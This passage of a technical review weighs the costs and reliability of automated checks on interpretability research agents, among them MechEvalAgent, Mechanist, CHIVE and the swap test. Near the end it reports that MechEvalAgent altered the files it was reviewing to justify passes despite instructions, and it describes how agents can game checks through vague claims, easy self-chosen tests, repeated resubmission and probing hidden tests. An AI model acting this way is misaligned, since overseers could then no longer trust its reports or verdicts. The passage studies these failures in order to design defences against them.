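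The experts probably missed fewer than 51 real errors. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times and failed an item if any review failed it. If each review wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, and these errors were independent, three reviews would together flag about 14%. Many of the disagreements were about what counts as redundant code. The experts strongly agreed with the agent's reasoning when they read it, but they were authors of the study and rated only one of the three reviews. The agent also missed 20 faults, including a figure from a single translation task that the report presented as an average over several.

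These reviews test whether researchers did what they say they did. A project could pass every item even if its carefully reproduced experiments were run on badly chosen units.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds checking into the system that does the research. One agent proposes a hypothesis and another runs the experiments. A verification agent then checks that every reported number comes from a completed experiment, and tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, data or model. If it doesn't, an iteration agent uses a review by a different company's model to help decide what to revise. The cycle continues until the finding passes or the revision budget runs out.

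One of Mechanist's findings concerns how models track other people's beliefs. Setting one head in Pythia-1B to zero cut the model's accuracy at reporting someone's mistaken belief from 86% to 34%. With the head removed, its accuracy at stating the facts was 71% and its general performance on text barely changed. Removing random heads had little effect. Mechanistic unit tests require similar controls.

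Mechanist and the systems it was compared with each tested the main claims of 16 recent papers without seeing the papers. Human experts rated the quality of Mechanist's experiments at 83% to 92%, depending on the criterion, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. The gap was smaller when language models did the rating, perhaps because experts noticed subtle errors that the models missed. The expert ratings are evidence that the experiments were sound, but they don't show how often Mechanist would accept a false claim, because all 16 claims came from published work.

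### What each check costs

A CHIVE investigation runs 5 to 15 experiments of 30 answers each, or 150 to 450 sampled responses. Karvonen and colleagues ran at least 10 experiments per investigation for their evaluation data, but 5 to 8 experiments of 10 answers each for their training data. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the typical error in the measured rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 answers and 9 with 30.

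A thorough investigation costs about $1.90, not including running the model under study. About half pays for the investigating agent, and $0.75 pays for five readings by a judge. The researchers think one reading would probably be enough, lowering the total to about $1.30. They also got successful investigations from an open model at less than 10% of the cost. A weaker investigator may choose less interesting edits, but the measured effect of each edit is just as valid.

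Many prompts produce nothing to test. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* ran the pipeline on 4,000 prompts and got usable questions from 656, about one in six.

The swap test involves no judge fees, but the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of units. The 18 heads of the name circuit form $18 \times 17/2 = 153$ pairs. With two swaps per pair and 40 examples, the test takes 12,240 runs. The 64 heads of the box-tracking circuit take 161,280 runs, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 824,000. An agent could avoid most of these runs by comparing each new head with one or two representatives of each group, but it might then overlook groups with varied members.

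Scoring labels is far cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares several methods:

- In *simulation*, a judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token.
- In *detection*, it picks out the passages on which the unit fires.
- In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the marked words are the ones that make the unit fire.
- *Embedding scoring* replaces the judge with a small model that measures how similar the label is to each passage.

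Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing agreed best with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 latents. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a detection method that costs $58 for a job that would cost an estimated $588 with a 70-billion-parameter judge.

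A score that takes little compute can be hard to interpret. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that SAEBench scores a latent by having a judge write a label from 15 passages, then use the label to pick out which of another 14 passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, and a rare latent will usually be inactive on them, so a judge that never picked any passage would be right about 71% of the time. The SAE with random weights in Chanin's audit scored 0.69, so almost all of its score could come from this baseline.

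The table compares the published figures.

| Check | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding score for a label | 4,000 tokens per latent | $0.0005 per latent |
| Odd-one-out test on an SAE for a protein model | 141 latents | $1.69 per interpretable latent found |
| HYVE, with a commercial model | About two components per circuit | $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit |
| CHIVE investigation | 50 to 450 responses | $0.90 to $1.90 |
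| Swap test | 12,240 runs for 18 heads | Computing time only |
| MechEvalAgent review | Under 30 minutes to about an hour | 2.2 hours for a human expert |

The protein figure is from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Judging only the latents that a filter marked as stable cut the cost per interpretable latent to $0.33, but it also reduced the number found from 17 to 9.

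Embedding scores for the 16 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $8,000, while an intervention test at $0.90 per latent would cost about $14 million. Developers can therefore afford to score every label but to intervene on only a fraction of the latents. Label scores are also the check that depends most on the latents being the right units.

### How many false claims get through

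Suppose agents produce 10,000 claims, of which 30% are true, and a check passes 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Then 2,850 true claims and 1,400 false ones pass, so about 33% of the claims that pass are false.

The table shows how this changes with a second check, and when agents can try again after a failure.

| Procedure | True claims passed | False claims passed | Share of passed claims that are false |
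|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2,850 | 1,400 | 33% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 2,708 | 280 | 9% |
| Two checks that make the same errors | 2,850 | 1,400 | 33% |
| One check, up to three attempts per claim | 3,000 | 3,416 | 53% |

A second check is worth paying for only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two ways of scoring the same labels would both pass a good description of a badly chosen latent, but an intervention might not. Running the cheaper check first also saves money, because the expensive one then has to test only 4,250 claims instead of 10,000. At $0.90 per claim, that would cost about $3,800 instead of $9,000.

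Better agents would help as much as better checks. If 60% of the claims were true, 12% of those that passed the same single check would be false. To cut that share from 33% to 5% without better claims, the check would have to pass only about 2% of false claims instead of 20%.

### What happens when agents work towards the check

The last row of the table assumes that an agent resubmits a failed claim and that each attempt has the same, independent chance of passing. HYVE and Mechanist both revise claims after a failed test. Honest revision turns some false claims into true ones, which the table ignores. But an agent that changes only the wording or the test inputs just gets another chance to pass by luck.

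An agent rewarded only for passing can also learn to make vague claims, because "this head matters for the task" is more likely to pass than "this head averages over all earlier positions". If the agent designs the test too, it can pick an easy one, as in the example of network Q. It can do either without intending to deceive. The agent that planned to test the averaging head by removing it may have overlooked the alternative, but the result would have been the same.

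In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also tended to play down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to the files and tracking every change.

Selecting the best of many results can also inflate a score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* suggests using the swap test to choose the most coherent of several groupings, which is sensible if the score is used only for that. Reporting the best grouping's score as a measure of the agent would overstate the agent's ability. On the acronym circuit, the best grouping scored 0.30, but the agent's average was −0.02.

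### Hidden tests, random audits and separate testers

The most direct remedy is to separate the test from the agent that writes the claim. CHIVE's fixed yes/no question, for example, stops the agent from redefining the behaviour to suit its explanation. For the test questions, a separate model describes each edit without seeing its effect, which stops the wording from giving away the answer. For a circuit, a developer could test the claim on names, sentence forms or swap pairs that the agent has never seen.

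A hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the agent sees its total score after each submission. By changing one answer at a time and watching the score, it could learn all the answers in about 100 submissions without understanding any of the questions. Developers can slow this by reporting only pass or fail and replacing the questions regularly.

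A stricter test that is too much work to run on every claim can be run on a random sample. If an auditor picks 200 of the 4,250 claims that passed in the example, about 66 should be false, which puts the error rate at 33%, give or take 6.5 points. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of claims, so 200 audits would be nearly as informative about four million claims. Human experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent 2.2 hours on each project, and at that rate 200 audits would take 440 hours. Random audits often miss rare faults, though. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200.

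The auditor can estimate how often the stricter test accepts false claims by mixing in claims known to be false. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes a simple version, in which each latent gets another latent's label. Detection accuracy fell from 0.80 with the right labels to 0.50 with the shuffled ones, which is chance. The shuffled labels test only whether a check notices a wrong description. To test for wrong units, the auditor would need to include latents from a damaged SAE.

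Separate testers help if they don't share the author's habits or information. In MechEvalAgent, the agent that repeats the experiments can't read the original report, and a different agent compares the two sets of results. Using a different company's model may protect less than it seems to, since Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised parts of the name circuit. A judge that has memorised the published answer may approve an explanation because it resembles that answer. CHIVE's verdicts on edits are less exposed to this problem because the model that reads the answers judges them one at a time and doesn't decide whether the explanation is right.
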